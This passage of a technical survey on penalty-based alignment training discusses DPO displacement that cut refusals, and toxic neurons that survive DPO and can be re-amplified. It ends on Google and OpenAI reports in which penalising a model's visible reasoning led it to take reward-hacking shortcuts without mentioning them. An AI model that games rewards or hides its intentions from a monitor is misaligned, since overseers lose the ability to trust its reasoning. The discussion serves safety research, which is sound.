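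The rows with the model's own replies come close to the comparison that was missing from the Constitutional AI experiments. SFT on these replies gave a harmfulness score of −1.44. DPO, which used the same good replies but also penalised the bad ones, improved the score to −2.97, and D2O improved it further to −4.27. SFT also cut the MMLU score to 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while DPO and D2O left it unchanged. This is good evidence that adding penalties works better than using good examples alone. But the penalties may not explain all of the improvement, because DPO and D2O also compare each reply's probability with the reference model's, which SFT does not.

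The version without moral instructions shows how much D2O relies on its anchors. Without those instructions, Alpaca often gave harmful replies to harmful prompts, so the training made one set of harmful replies more likely and another less likely. The model ended up almost as harmful as before, a worse result than training with no anchors. D2O doesn't need people to write good replies, but the model must be able to produce them, and people wrote the 11 instructions that got it to do so. Duan and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. A model that could not write decent replies even when instructed to would have nothing useful to learn from its own output.

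Better anchors mainly improve helpfulness. In a separate experiment with Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, the researchers had the model correct its own replies and used GPT-4o to check their quality. The harmfulness score hardly changed, from −15.13 to −15.35, but the helpfulness score rose from −2.16 to 0.78.

### Adding a penalty to supervised fine-tuning

PT-ALIGN, which Xu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs*, introduced, makes the role of the penalty easier to see because it adds one directly to SFT. The model being trained writes its own data, with fewer than 50 human annotations to guide it. For each of 16,020 harmful instructions, it writes a safe reply under one set of rules and a severely toxic reply under another. The loss is

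L = (SFT loss on the safe reply) + λ · (unlikelihood loss on the toxic reply),

where λ, the weight of the penalty, is 0.4. If both replies start with the same words, the method leaves those words out of the penalty, which would otherwise work against the SFT loss.

The researchers applied this to the pretrained 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. An automatic judge gave its replies an average harm score of 2.21 before training, 0.43 after SFT on the safe replies alone, and 0.30 when the penalty was added. The safe replies alone therefore accounted for 93% of the total reduction. On a multiple-choice test of harmlessness, the models trained with and without the penalty both scored 98.3%.

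The apparent benefit for helpfulness is larger. On a multiple-choice test of which reply is more helpful, the score fell from 81.4% to 76.3% after SFT, but stayed at 81.4% with the penalty. But the test has only 59 questions, so the difference is three answers. The benefit also depended on the penalty's weight, λ. The score was 78.0% with λ at 0.1 or 0.7, and 76.3% with λ at 1, the same as without a penalty.

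DPO did much worse on the same pairs, with a harm score of 1.12, although it had beaten SFT in the experiments with Alpaca. This may be because DPO scores each reply relative to a reference model, which here was a pretrained model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. SFT may have been better at teaching such a model the basic form of a safe answer.

Xu and colleagues chose extremely toxic replies because ordinary preference data often pairs two replies that are about equally safe. In mathematics, however, there is evidence that near misses teach a model more than random errors do. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on this evidence by training a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. The best kind of bad example probably depends on what the developer wants to prevent. Extreme examples show a model that abuse is unwelcome, but they give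 it little help in recognising a polite, well-organised reply that contains dangerous instructions.

### The argument from prohibitions

Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that these methods work because it is easier to specify what is wrong than what is good. The title refers to the idea of improving something by removing its faults. The paper has no experiments of its own.

Cheng begins with preferences. Which of two replies is better depends on who is asking, what they already know and how they plan to use the answer. Qualities such as accuracy, tone and detail also affect one another, since an expert and a beginner need different amounts of detail. Cheng argues that no finite set of comparisons can capture all this, so the model learns crude substitutes, such as agreeing with the user, because people who compare replies sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct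 one.

Prohibitions are supposed to be simpler. A checker can answer yes or no to whether a reply contradicts itself or contains instructions for making a weapon, and can apply each rule separately without knowing everything that people value. Cheng likens this to the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science, in which one counterexample refutes a general claim but no number of confirming cases proves it.

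Each new prohibition rules out some replies and never readmits any. Cheng therefore argues that, with enough prohibitions, the few remaining replies will all be roughly acceptable, and what the model learned in pretraining will be enough for it to produce one of them.

The model that answered harmful questions with blank space is a problem for this argument, because an empty reply breaks no prohibition. A developer could forbid empty replies, then nonsense, irrelevant answers and needless refusals. But forbidding a model from failing to help amounts to requiring it to help, which brings back all the difficulties that Cheng finds in preferences.

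A penalty also moves probability from one reply to others, which may include replies that the developer penalised earlier, so training does not rule replies out in the way the argument assumes. In the "You are an absolute" example, one step of unlikelihood training against "idiot" left "idiot" at 0.36 and "moron" at 0.51. If the next step penalises "moron", its probability falls to 0.31, but "idiot" rises back to 0.54. Repeated penalties on both would eventually favour "legend". But there are thousands of possible insults, so the developer would need examples that cover most of them, or a model that recognises what they have in common.

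How easy a prohibition is to check depends on the kind of harm. Cheng's argument suits slurs fairly well but dangerous information less well, because the harm from such information depends on who is asking. People and classifiers also often disagree about which replies are harmful. When Duan and colleagues ran a classifier on the replies that human annotators had marked as unsafe, it flagged only 47% of them, compared with 41% of the whole dataset.

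### The evidence from mathematics

The strongest evidence Cheng cites is an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which penalties for wrong answers improved a mathematics model about as much as ordinary reinforcement learning did. Mathematics suits penalties unusually well because a program can check each answer and, unlike a reward model's scores, an answer's correctness doesn't depend on what else is in the batch. The models also came from the Qwen family, which is known for strong reasoning. Zhu and colleagues leave open how well the method would work on subjective tasks.

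Even in mathematics, penalties alone were not clearly the best choice. They beat rewards at the first attempt on the standard test, but rewards did slightly better on two sets of competition problems, solving 11.6% of problems compared with 10.0% on one and 62.6% versus 60.9% on the other. Training with penalties alone also made the model noticeably worse after hundreds of steps.

Zhu and colleagues avoided this decline by keeping the penalties at full strength and adding rewards at a tenth of their usual weight. On the standard test, this version solved 76.6% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 75.7% for penalties alone, and it kept nearly all of the model's range. The small amount of positive training stabilised the penalties, much as the KL term and the anchors did for harmful text.

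Cheng's other examples include more positive training than Cheng's argument implies. D2O trained the model on 154,176 of its own replies, and Yao and colleagues used ordinary answers to keep their model working. The NPO experiments involved facts about invented authors, not harmful behaviour. Constitutional AI, whose principles Cheng describes as mainly negative, also trains on good answers, and some of its principles describe a good reply.

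Cheng also treats a prohibition and a penalty as nearly the same, although a developer can teach a prohibition by example. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) did so by training a model to disagree with descriptions of undesirable traits. At the same level of resistance to attacks, this model kept about 19% more of its score on a short version of MMLU than models whose training included agreeing with descriptions of desirable traits. This supports Cheng's view that concentrating on what people reject is useful. But the model learned by producing the right response, disagreement, so the result is not evidence that training requires a penalty.

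Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and an appropriate tone may be hard to define by what to avoid, and proposes using prohibitions for safety and accuracy and preferences for the rest. But a single reply has to satisfy both. When someone asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, a refusal breaks no safety rule but withholds the warning that would keep the person safe.

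## Preference training that made models refuse less

Razin and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO) to teach two chatbots to refuse unsafe requests more often, but both ended up refusing far fewer than before. This happened even though DPO pairs every penalised reply with a preferred one, which should prevent the damage that gradient ascent can do.

The cause was likelihood displacement, in which training reduces the loss but makes the preferred replies less likely on average. This can happen with DPO because its loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies. Suppose the preferred reply starts with a probability of 0.6 and the rejected reply with 0.3, a ratio of 2. Changing these to 0.8 and 0.1 would raise the ratio to 8, while lowering them to 0.3 and 0.01 would raise it to 30. Lowering both would therefore give the smaller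 loss, although the total probability of all other replies would rise from 0.1 to 0.69. The loss doesn't depend on what those other replies are.

Displacement does no harm if the probability moves to replies as good as the preferred one, such as rewordings of it. Razin and colleagues call this benign displacement, and use "catastrophic" for cases where the probability moves to much worse replies.

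### "No", "Never" and "Yes"

The simplest demonstration uses one-word replies. Each prompt gave a statement about whether the end justifies the means and asked whether the model would say it. The researchers first used SFT to teach three open models to answer in one word. They then ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt with one pair of answers, such as "No" preferred to "Never". The table shows averages over up to ten runs, each with a different prompt.

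| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Largest fall in the preferred word's probability | Notable gains by words with a different meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |
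| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The preferred word lost probability in every case. When the two words had opposite meanings, the probability went to other spellings of the preferred word, such as "yes" without a capital. When they had similar meanings, words with the opposite meaning also gained probability.

However, the swing to the opposite meaning was brief. The table shows the largest fall between any two steps, not between the start and end of training. When OLMo was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", "Yes" had gained 0.40 by the fifth step. By the 25th step, "Yes" was no longer among the top gainers, and lower-case "no" with a space before it had gained 0.90. The fall from 0.85 to 0.01 therefore seems to be largely a change of spelling. In Gemma, affirmative words were among the top gainers in at most three of the ten runs.

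Limiting the gap between the two replies does not prevent the swing. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO, trains the model toward a fixed gap instead of an ever larger one. When the researchers trained OLMo with IPO, using smaller steps, "Yes" still gained 0.50 by the 25th step before "no" took over.

### Why similar replies cause displacement

In the example of the chatbot with three replies, where each reply had its own logit, one DPO step made the preferred reply more likely. In a real model, the logits depend on one another. At each point in a text, the network produces a hidden vector h, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. Each token z has its own vector, W(z), and the token's logit is the inner product W(z) · h, which is large when the two vectors point the same way.

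DPO can change h, and for one-word replies it moves h in the direction W(y⁺) − W(y⁻). The logit of any token z then changes in proportion to

W(z) · [W(y⁺) − W(y⁻)].

Suppose the vectors have only two entries, the first for how negative a word is and the second for how emphatic it is. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (2, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, −1), which points towards less negative and less emphatic words. A step of size 1 in that direction lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and the logit of "Never" by 3, and raises the logit of "Yes" by 1.

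| Word | Probability before | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Never | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Yes | 0.10 | 0.54 |

The loss has fallen because "No" is now about 15 times as likely as "Never", up from twice as likely, but the most likely answer is "Yes".

Real training also changes the tokens' own vectors, which makes "No" more likely again. Whether "No" becomes less likely overall depends on which effect is larger. Razin and colleagues measured how much of W(y⁺) − W(y⁻) lies along the preferred word's vector and how much lies at right angles to it. The part at right angles was longer in all six cases. For Gemma and the pair "No" and "Never", it had length 3.14, compared with 0.16 for the part along the vector, so hardly any of the push was towards "No" itself.

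This also limits what the squeezing effect can explain. Ren and Sutherland suggested that it causes displacement, but their mathematical analysis keeps the hidden vectors fixed. Razin and colleagues prove that under this assumption the preferred reply never becomes less likely, because training raises its probability more than squeezing lowers it.

A longer reply has a hidden vector at every position. Write H⁺ for the sum of these vectors over the preferred reply and H⁻ for the sum over the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

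CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺.

The score takes how closely the preferred reply resembles the rejected one and subtracts how closely it resembles itself. The higher the score, the more the penalty on the rejected reply also makes the preferred reply less likely. For "No" and "Never", the same calculation on the two-entry word vectors gives 2 − 1 = 1, which is how far the logit of "No" fell.

The score simplifies the full theory, in which each pair of positions has a weight that can be positive or negative. The researchers set all the weights to 1 because most were positive. To test the score, they ranked pairs of replies from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and trained models on groups of 512 pairs with similar scores. Preferred replies lost more probability in groups with higher scores, but became more likely in the lowest-scoring group. The number of edits needed to turn one reply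 into the other did not predict displacement.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also points to similarity between replies. One training step on a preferred reply made paraphrases of it more likely too, and the paper suggests that this spillover may cause displacement. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) disputes that displacement is a fault. It argues that when a preference combines many criteria, a well-trained model spreads its probability over more replies than the reference model does, so replies that were already very likely must lose some. That could explain many benign cases, but it doesn't explain the fall in refusals well, because the training there had a single, narrow goal.

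### Two refusals in a pair

The safety experiment used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, chatbots that already refused most unsafe requests. The requests came from SORRY-Bench. Razin and colleagues removed a few and used 85% of the remaining 435 for training. Each chatbot wrote two replies to every request, and a judge model labelled each reply as a refusal or non-refusal. If only one reply was a refusal, it was always preferred. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them.

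More than 70% of the preference pairs contained two refusals. One request was for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's preferred reply declined to write an email encouraging women to join such a scheme, while its rejected reply declined to help with a pyramid scheme. DPO penalised a good refusal because a reward model scored another one slightly higher, and after training Llama wrote the email.

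The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on the test requests. The common trade-off between helpfulness and safety in safety training cannot explain these results, because the researchers trained only for refusal.

They then compared three remedies. The first adds an SFT loss on the preferred reply to the DPO loss, so that training directly raises that reply's probability. The second replaces the chatbots' own pairs with human-labelled replies from many models, with refusals always preferred to non-refusals. The third keeps only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest CHES scores. To compute these scores, the researchers averaged the hidden vectors instead of summing them, because the original score tends to be high when the rejected reply is long. The table shows the average change in the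 natural logarithm of the preferred replies' probability.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Effect on refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large fall |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No fall |
| DPO on the 5% least similar pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger rise than with the SFT term |

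All three remedies prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering did not prevent displacement. The preferred replies still became much less likely after filtering, but the chatbots refused more often, presumably because the probability shifted to other refusals. The SFT term made the preferred replies more likely but increased refusals less than filtering did. A developer who monitors only the probability of the preferred replies could therefore choose the worse remedy.

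The filtered set contained only about 18 pairs. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked similarly well, but refusals fell again when more were kept. Pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have the lowest scores, so discarding pairs in which both responses refuse or neither does might achieve much of the same effect. The refusal rates cover only unsafe requests, so a remedy that also made models refuse safe ones would score just as well.

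Developers have used DPO successfully on many chatbots, and Razin and colleagues do not claim that it usually makes models less safe. They think displacement is often benign when the aim is to follow instructions better. In their experiment, DPO caused harm when applied to chatbots that already refused most requests, using pairs the chatbots had written themselves. Developers who train in several rounds do the same thing, and the more often a chatbot already refuses, the more of its pairs will consist of two refusals.

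### Displacement without a loss of safety

Later work confirms that displacement is common but does not confirm that it makes models comply. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred and rejected replies both become less likely on average, even in data the model has not trained on. In *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025), DPO training towards refusals and safe answers reduced the share of successful attacks from 30% to 10% on 60 prompts.

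In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) observed displacement and better safety together. They gave eight pretrained models SFT on general instructions and then trained them on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Their methods included DPO, IPO and SafeDPO, a variant of DPO that always prefers a safe reply to an unsafe one and discards pairs of two unsafe replies. In a Gemma model they tracked, DPO and SafeDPO made the preferred replies much less likely. Yet across the eight models, these two methods were among the best at reducing harmful replies, though they also increased over-refusal and worsened answers to ordinary requests. IPO caused little over-refusal but improved safety only slightly.

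Displacement accompanied fewer refusals in one experiment and too many in the other, possibly because the preference pairs differed. In the SORRY-Bench pairs, both replies were usually refusals, so lowering the probability of both made refusals less likely. In PKU-SafeRLHF, both replies are often unsafe, so lowering the probability of both makes harmful answers less likely. This explanation fits DPO better than SafeDPO, which never trains on pairs of unsafe replies.

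Cherednichenko and Klypa propose a loss of their own, also called Suan:

L = −log σ( log p(y⁺) − log p(y⁻) + τ ) + β · Σ log cosh( ½ log[p(y)/p₀(y)] ),

where the sum runs over both replies and τ is a constant that they set to 1. The first term compares the replies' actual probabilities, whereas DPO compares their changes since the start of training. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore has little effect, while DPO would initially give it the same weight as any other pair. The function log cosh is zero at zero and grows in both directions, so the second term resists any large change in either reply's probability. It holds the preferred reply up and keeps the penalty from pushing the rejected reply down without limit.

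Models trained with Suan were nearly as harmless as those trained with DPO, refused fewer harmless requests and gave better answers. The main comparison somewhat favours Suan, because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings but used published defaults for the other methods. But in a separate test on Llama 3.1, they also varied β for DPO and SafeDPO, and Suan still did better on over-refusal and helpfulness.

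*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) is more theoretical. It looks for alternatives to the KL divergence in DPO's objective that would stop the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected replies from falling towards zero.

### Side effects that an SFT term does not prevent

Adding an SFT term is the simplest of these remedies, but it does not preserve everything else the model can do besides giving the preferred reply. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 pairs of answers about company filings, using DPO with an SFT term. The probability of the preferred answers stayed almost the same throughout, and more than 96% of the growing gap between preferred and rejected answers came from the rejected ones becoming less likely.

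Yuan then tested the model on three tasks with strict output formats and averaged the results over eight training runs. Accuracy fell by only 0.55 percentage points at extracting details from a filing. It fell by 3.5 points at writing commands for a search tool, a task that some of the training pairs covered, and by 30 points at sorting questions into five categories. The sorting task requires a short label, while most of the preferred answers in training were long passages of prose.

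The penalty may not have caused the damage, since the SFT term also trained the model to write long answers. Yuan did not train a version without that term, and the study did not test refusals. But the study shows that a developer can prevent displacement and still damage abilities that the training pairs do not cover.

### Displacement in reinforcement learning

The SORRY-Bench pairs came from the chatbots before training, so when the chatbots began to comply with unsafe requests, no new pairs penalised them. Reinforcement learning should correct this kind of mistake more easily, because the model keeps writing new replies. If harmful replies become more common, they appear in later batches and get low scores.

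A milder form of displacement still occurs. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, studied group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training models to reason. The model writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight answers are correct, each correct one has a weight of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so training pushes each wrong answer down three times as strongly as it pushes each correct one up.

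Deng and colleagues trained a model for one step on each of a set of maths questions, resetting it to the original model each time. The correct answers became only slightly more likely on some questions and less likely on others, an effect the researchers call lazy likelihood displacement. When they removed the penalties on wrong answers, the likelihood of the correct answers rose much more on most questions.

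The affected questions often had wrong answers that were nearly right. One question asked how many prime numbers below 30 are odd. The model listed the primes correctly but missed 29 when counting the odd ones, so it answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises every token of such an answer equally, including the correct steps, which also appear in correct answers to the same question. The same problem arises when training penalises one refusal in favour of another.

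The researchers' remedy extends the idea behind the CHES score to single tokens. It measures how strongly penalising each token of a wrong answer would hold back the correct answers, and weakens the penalty where this effect is large. PT-ALIGN applies the idea more crudely by exempting from the penalty the opening words that a safe and a toxic reply share.

Across five comparisons, the remedy raised average scores on a set of maths tests by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points over ordinary GRPO. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-3B, which scored 31.4% before training, 33.9% after GRPO and 36.3% with the remedy. That gain is less reliable than it looks, because nearly all of it came from solving five more problems on one small test.

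Removing the penalties altogether was worse than leaving them unchanged. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 41.1% with ordinary GRPO and 39.8% with rewards alone, even though rewards alone had usually made the correct answers more likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* also recommends adjusting the penalty token by token instead of removing it.

Displacement may do more damage when training is less stable. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) links displacement to the collapse of GRPO training in models that use search tools. In its analysis, displacement of correct answers is worst when the wrong answers resemble them, as the CHES score predicts, and when the model already gave the wrong answers low probability.

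## What penalised text leaves inside a model

A penalty can make a chatbot's insults very rare without removing its ability to write them. An ordinary test would not show whether the ability remains, because the chatbot would be equally polite either way. Whether it remains matters when someone tries to bring the insults back, either with a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's training, or by training the model further.

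### Swearing neurons in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the ability inside GPT-2 medium, a small early model, before and after DPO taught it to avoid toxic text. The model has 24 layers, which add to the hidden vector h one after another. Each layer contains 4,096 neurons, and together they add

Σ mᵢ vᵢ, where mᵢ = g(kᵢ · h).

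Each neuron has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The function g leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into numbers close to zero, so a neuron is active when h points in roughly the same direction as its key. An active neuron adds its value to h, which makes some words more likely and others less likely.

To find the neurons that promote toxic words, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell toxic online comments from harmless ones using only the model's hidden vectors. It was right 94% of the time. The classifier's weights give a toxic direction, and they picked the 128 neurons whose values were closest to that direction. One of these neurons mainly promoted swear words, and another promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

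For DPO, the researchers used Wikipedia sentences as prompts. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's own, and the rejected one came from steering the model towards toxic text. Training took about 6,000 pairs. They then tested the model on 1,199 openings from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to provoke extreme replies. The table gives average toxicity, as scored by the Perspective tool, and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

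| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| GPT-2, subtracting one toxic neuron's value from the last hidden vector | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| GPT-2, subtracting the toxic direction | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| GPT-2 after DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |
| GPT-2 after DPO, with seven toxic neurons' keys multiplied by 10 | 0.458 | 23.3 |

DPO more than halved toxicity but barely changed the model's parameters. The toxic neurons kept nearly the same keys and values but were less active. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in h, away from the toxic neurons' keys. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO left the model able to write toxic text but bypassed that ability.

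The last row of the table shows a test of this conclusion. Suppose the inner product of h with a toxic neuron's key was 2 before DPO and 0.2 afterwards. Multiplying the key by 10 brings the inner product back to 2, so the neuron is as active as it was before DPO. Doing this to the keys of seven toxic neurons returned the model to its original toxicity, with no further training.

Lee and colleagues say the multiplication enlarges the region in which the neurons are active. That can't be quite right, because multiplying a negative inner product by 10 leaves it negative. The seven neurons must still have been weakly active on some prompts after DPO, so DPO had not fully bypassed them. Amplifying the same neurons tenfold would probably make the original GPT-2 swear more too. The test therefore shows that the toxic neurons still work, but it is weaker evidence that DPO had only taught the model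 to avoid them.

The researchers suspect that the changes were small because DPO discourages the model from drifting away from the reference model. SFT has no such constraint, but there is little sign that it removes abilities either. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work on artificial tasks in which fine-tuning only added a "wrapper" in the model's last layers. This fits the evidence that safety training often changes little beyond the first few words of a reply. A developer who avoids penalties and relies on good examples is therefore unlikely to erase what the model learned in pretraining.

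### A change spread across the network

Later work confirms that DPO changes the parameters very little, but disputes the importance of the toxic neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the experiment with GPT-2 and three larger models. In the pre-DPO version of each model, they set the activity of the 256 most toxic neurons to its average level after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by suppressing these neurons, this change alone should have reduced toxicity almost as much as DPO did.

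It came nowhere near. The table gives toxicity as rated by Detoxify, so the scores for GPT-2 differ from those of Lee and colleagues.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
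| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% |

The rest of the effect came from small shifts throughout the network. Between 52% and 58% of all neurons contributed less to the toxic direction after DPO, and the others contributed more. These opposing changes largely cancelled out, and the reduction in toxicity was the net result. Some neurons whose values point away from the toxic direction helped by becoming more active. DPO strengthened polite alternatives as well as weakening toxic words, as expected from its loss.

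Yang and colleagues sort the neurons that contributed less to toxicity after DPO into four groups, by whether their values point towards or away from the toxic direction and whether their activity was positive or negative before DPO. Copying the activity of all four groups gave toxicity scores between 0.138 and 0.278, lower than DPO's in two models and slightly higher in the other two. But the four groups make up more than half of the neurons, and the researchers selected them because they had moved in the right direction. The result therefore confirms that the change is widespread but doesn't identify a particular mechanism.

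Lee and colleagues suggested that a developer might eliminate the toxic regions of a model, or retrain only the parameters responsible for them. A diffuse change makes this harder to plan. However, the percentages in the table measure how much DPO relied on the toxic neurons, not how much toxicity a developer could remove by deleting them. In GPT-2, subtracting one neuron's value cut toxicity by a third.

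Yang and colleagues also reduced toxicity without preference training, by slightly shifting neurons' activity as the model wrote. The direction of each shift depended on how the neuron's value aligned with the toxic direction. At one setting, toxicity in all four models was lower than after DPO, ranging from 0.098 to 0.200. But the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences shared fewer words with the originals than they did after DPO, so some quality was lost. The method suppresses toxicity by design, because it changes no parameters.

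Both studies concern pretrained models that complete sentences with or without offensive words. They do not test whether preference training also leaves dangerous knowledge in place. Researchers who develop unlearning methods to remove such knowledge usually assume that it does.

### Passwords seen only as text to avoid

Penalising a specific text may also cause a model to memorise it, because the model has to distinguish that text from similar texts in order to make it less likely than they are. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested whether a model could later reproduce text it had only been trained to avoid.

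The model was Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters, and the texts were random passwords. Each consisted of 16 tokens from a set of 26, so the best anyone could do without having memorised a password was to guess each token with a probability of 1 in 26. Of the passwords, 2,560 were "negative", meaning that the training penalised them. As Roger's post *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* describes, training had three phases:

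1. The model learned the format by imitating other random passwords after the word "regular". By the end, it guessed at the level of chance.
2. DPO then trained it to prefer new random passwords to the negative ones, again after the word "regular". Each negative password appeared 60 times, so the model could learn to recognise it and give it a very low probability.
3. Finally, the model learned to write 95% of the negative passwords after the word "reverse", while the training from the first two phases continued.

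The remaining 5%, or 128 passwords, were the test. Training never encouraged the model to write them after either word. Yet their likelihood after "reverse" rose to 13% above chance, averaged over eight training runs. The model had partly learned a general rule, that "reverse" called for whatever it had been avoiding, rather than only the passwords it had practised.

The 13% seems to apply to each token, since Roger's measure averages over tokens. That would raise the probability of a correct token from 3.8% to about 4.3%, and make a correct 16-token password about seven times as likely as chance. But chance is about 1 in 4 × 10²², so the model would still practically never write one.

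Roger also designed the experiment to produce the effect. He froze half of the network in the second phase so that DPO could not change it, because if the memorising took place in the last layers, the model could not use the memory in another context. This explains freezing the later half, as the post's description of the training specifies, although its results section names the first half. Without the freeze, the model didn't generalise to the 128 passwords. Roger expects the freeze to matter less in much larger networks, but the post reports the effect only for some Pythia models, and only when the test passwords made up less than a quarter of the negative ones.

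The 13% is also a temporary peak, measured when the test passwords were most likely during the third phase. Picking the best moment inflates any result a little, but random passwords measured the same way stayed slightly below chance, so the selection does not explain the effect.

A more direct leak requires no third phase. If a model gives most of the 26 tokens a probability of about 4% and one almost zero, anyone who can see the probabilities can guess that the unlikely token belongs to a penalised password. They could repeat this for each position to recover the whole password.

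Roger worries about a developer who finds a chatbot exploiting an unknown security flaw and penalises it for doing so. The training example contains the flaw, so information about it could leak into the model. Roger recommends that developers limit sensitive information in training data, even if it always receives the lowest reward, or show that such leaks are very unlikely.

For most offensive text, what stays in the model hardly matters, because the model already learned the common slurs in pretraining and penalising them adds nothing new. Roger points out that jailbreaks mostly recover things a model could already produce before its safety training. The risk comes from penalised text that contains something the model had not learned, such as a real person's address in a red-teaming conversation or a synthesis route that the developer had filtered out of the pretraining data.

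The source of the penalised text therefore matters. PT-ALIGN has the model write its own toxic replies, which can contain little information that the model does not already contain. Replies from human experts or stronger models are riskier. Tagging a secret as bad text does not protect it, since the model still learns to write it. A cautious developer could cut the sensitive details from a bad example and still penalise the opening offer to provide them. This precaution seems sensible more than urgent, because the measured effect is small and contrived.

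### Penalising what the grader can see

Many chatbots now write out their reasoning before they reply, which gives developers another place to look for bad behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a training run that put direct pressure on this reasoning, in effect penalising the model for mentioning shortcuts there. A shortcut is a way of getting a reward without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem.

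*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main results. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Much of the 61% fall would then reflect briefer or vaguer admissions rather than fewer of them.

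Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the silence. The comparison does not show that the penalty also caused the increase in shortcuts, because reinforcement learning can produce that by itself when shortcuts earn rewards. It was a small run, and none of Google's released models came from it.

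The formula for the RLHF optimum shows how a penalty on visible text can have this effect. Suppose a shortcut earns 2 points, and honest work earns 1 on average because it sometimes fails. The grader deducts 2 points from any shortcut the model mentions, and β is 1.

| Behaviour | Reference probability | Optimum without the penalty | Optimum with the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
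| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Honest work | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.66 |

In this example, the penalty halves the total probability of a shortcut, from 0.69 to 0.34, but doubles the probability of a silent one. Silent shortcuts rise from a ninth of the total to nearly half. A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would believe that training had cut shortcuts by 70%. The calculation doesn't assume that the model intends to deceive. The penalty moves probability away from text that the grader recognises, and some of it goes to text that takes the same shortcut without mentioning it.

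OpenAI had already warned in 2025 that models whose reasoning is strongly supervised can learn to hide their intentions while continuing to misbehave. A small amount of this training had improved the models' behaviour, as in the example. OpenAI later discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some of its own models. Its account, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, reports no clear loss in how well the reasoning revealed misbehaviour, though OpenAI could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

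The two companies' results may differ because their penalties varied in strength or duration. The models may also differ in their ability to hide things. According to Vincent Cheng, Google's Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what appears in their written reasoning. OpenAI still aims to avoid grading the reasoning at all.

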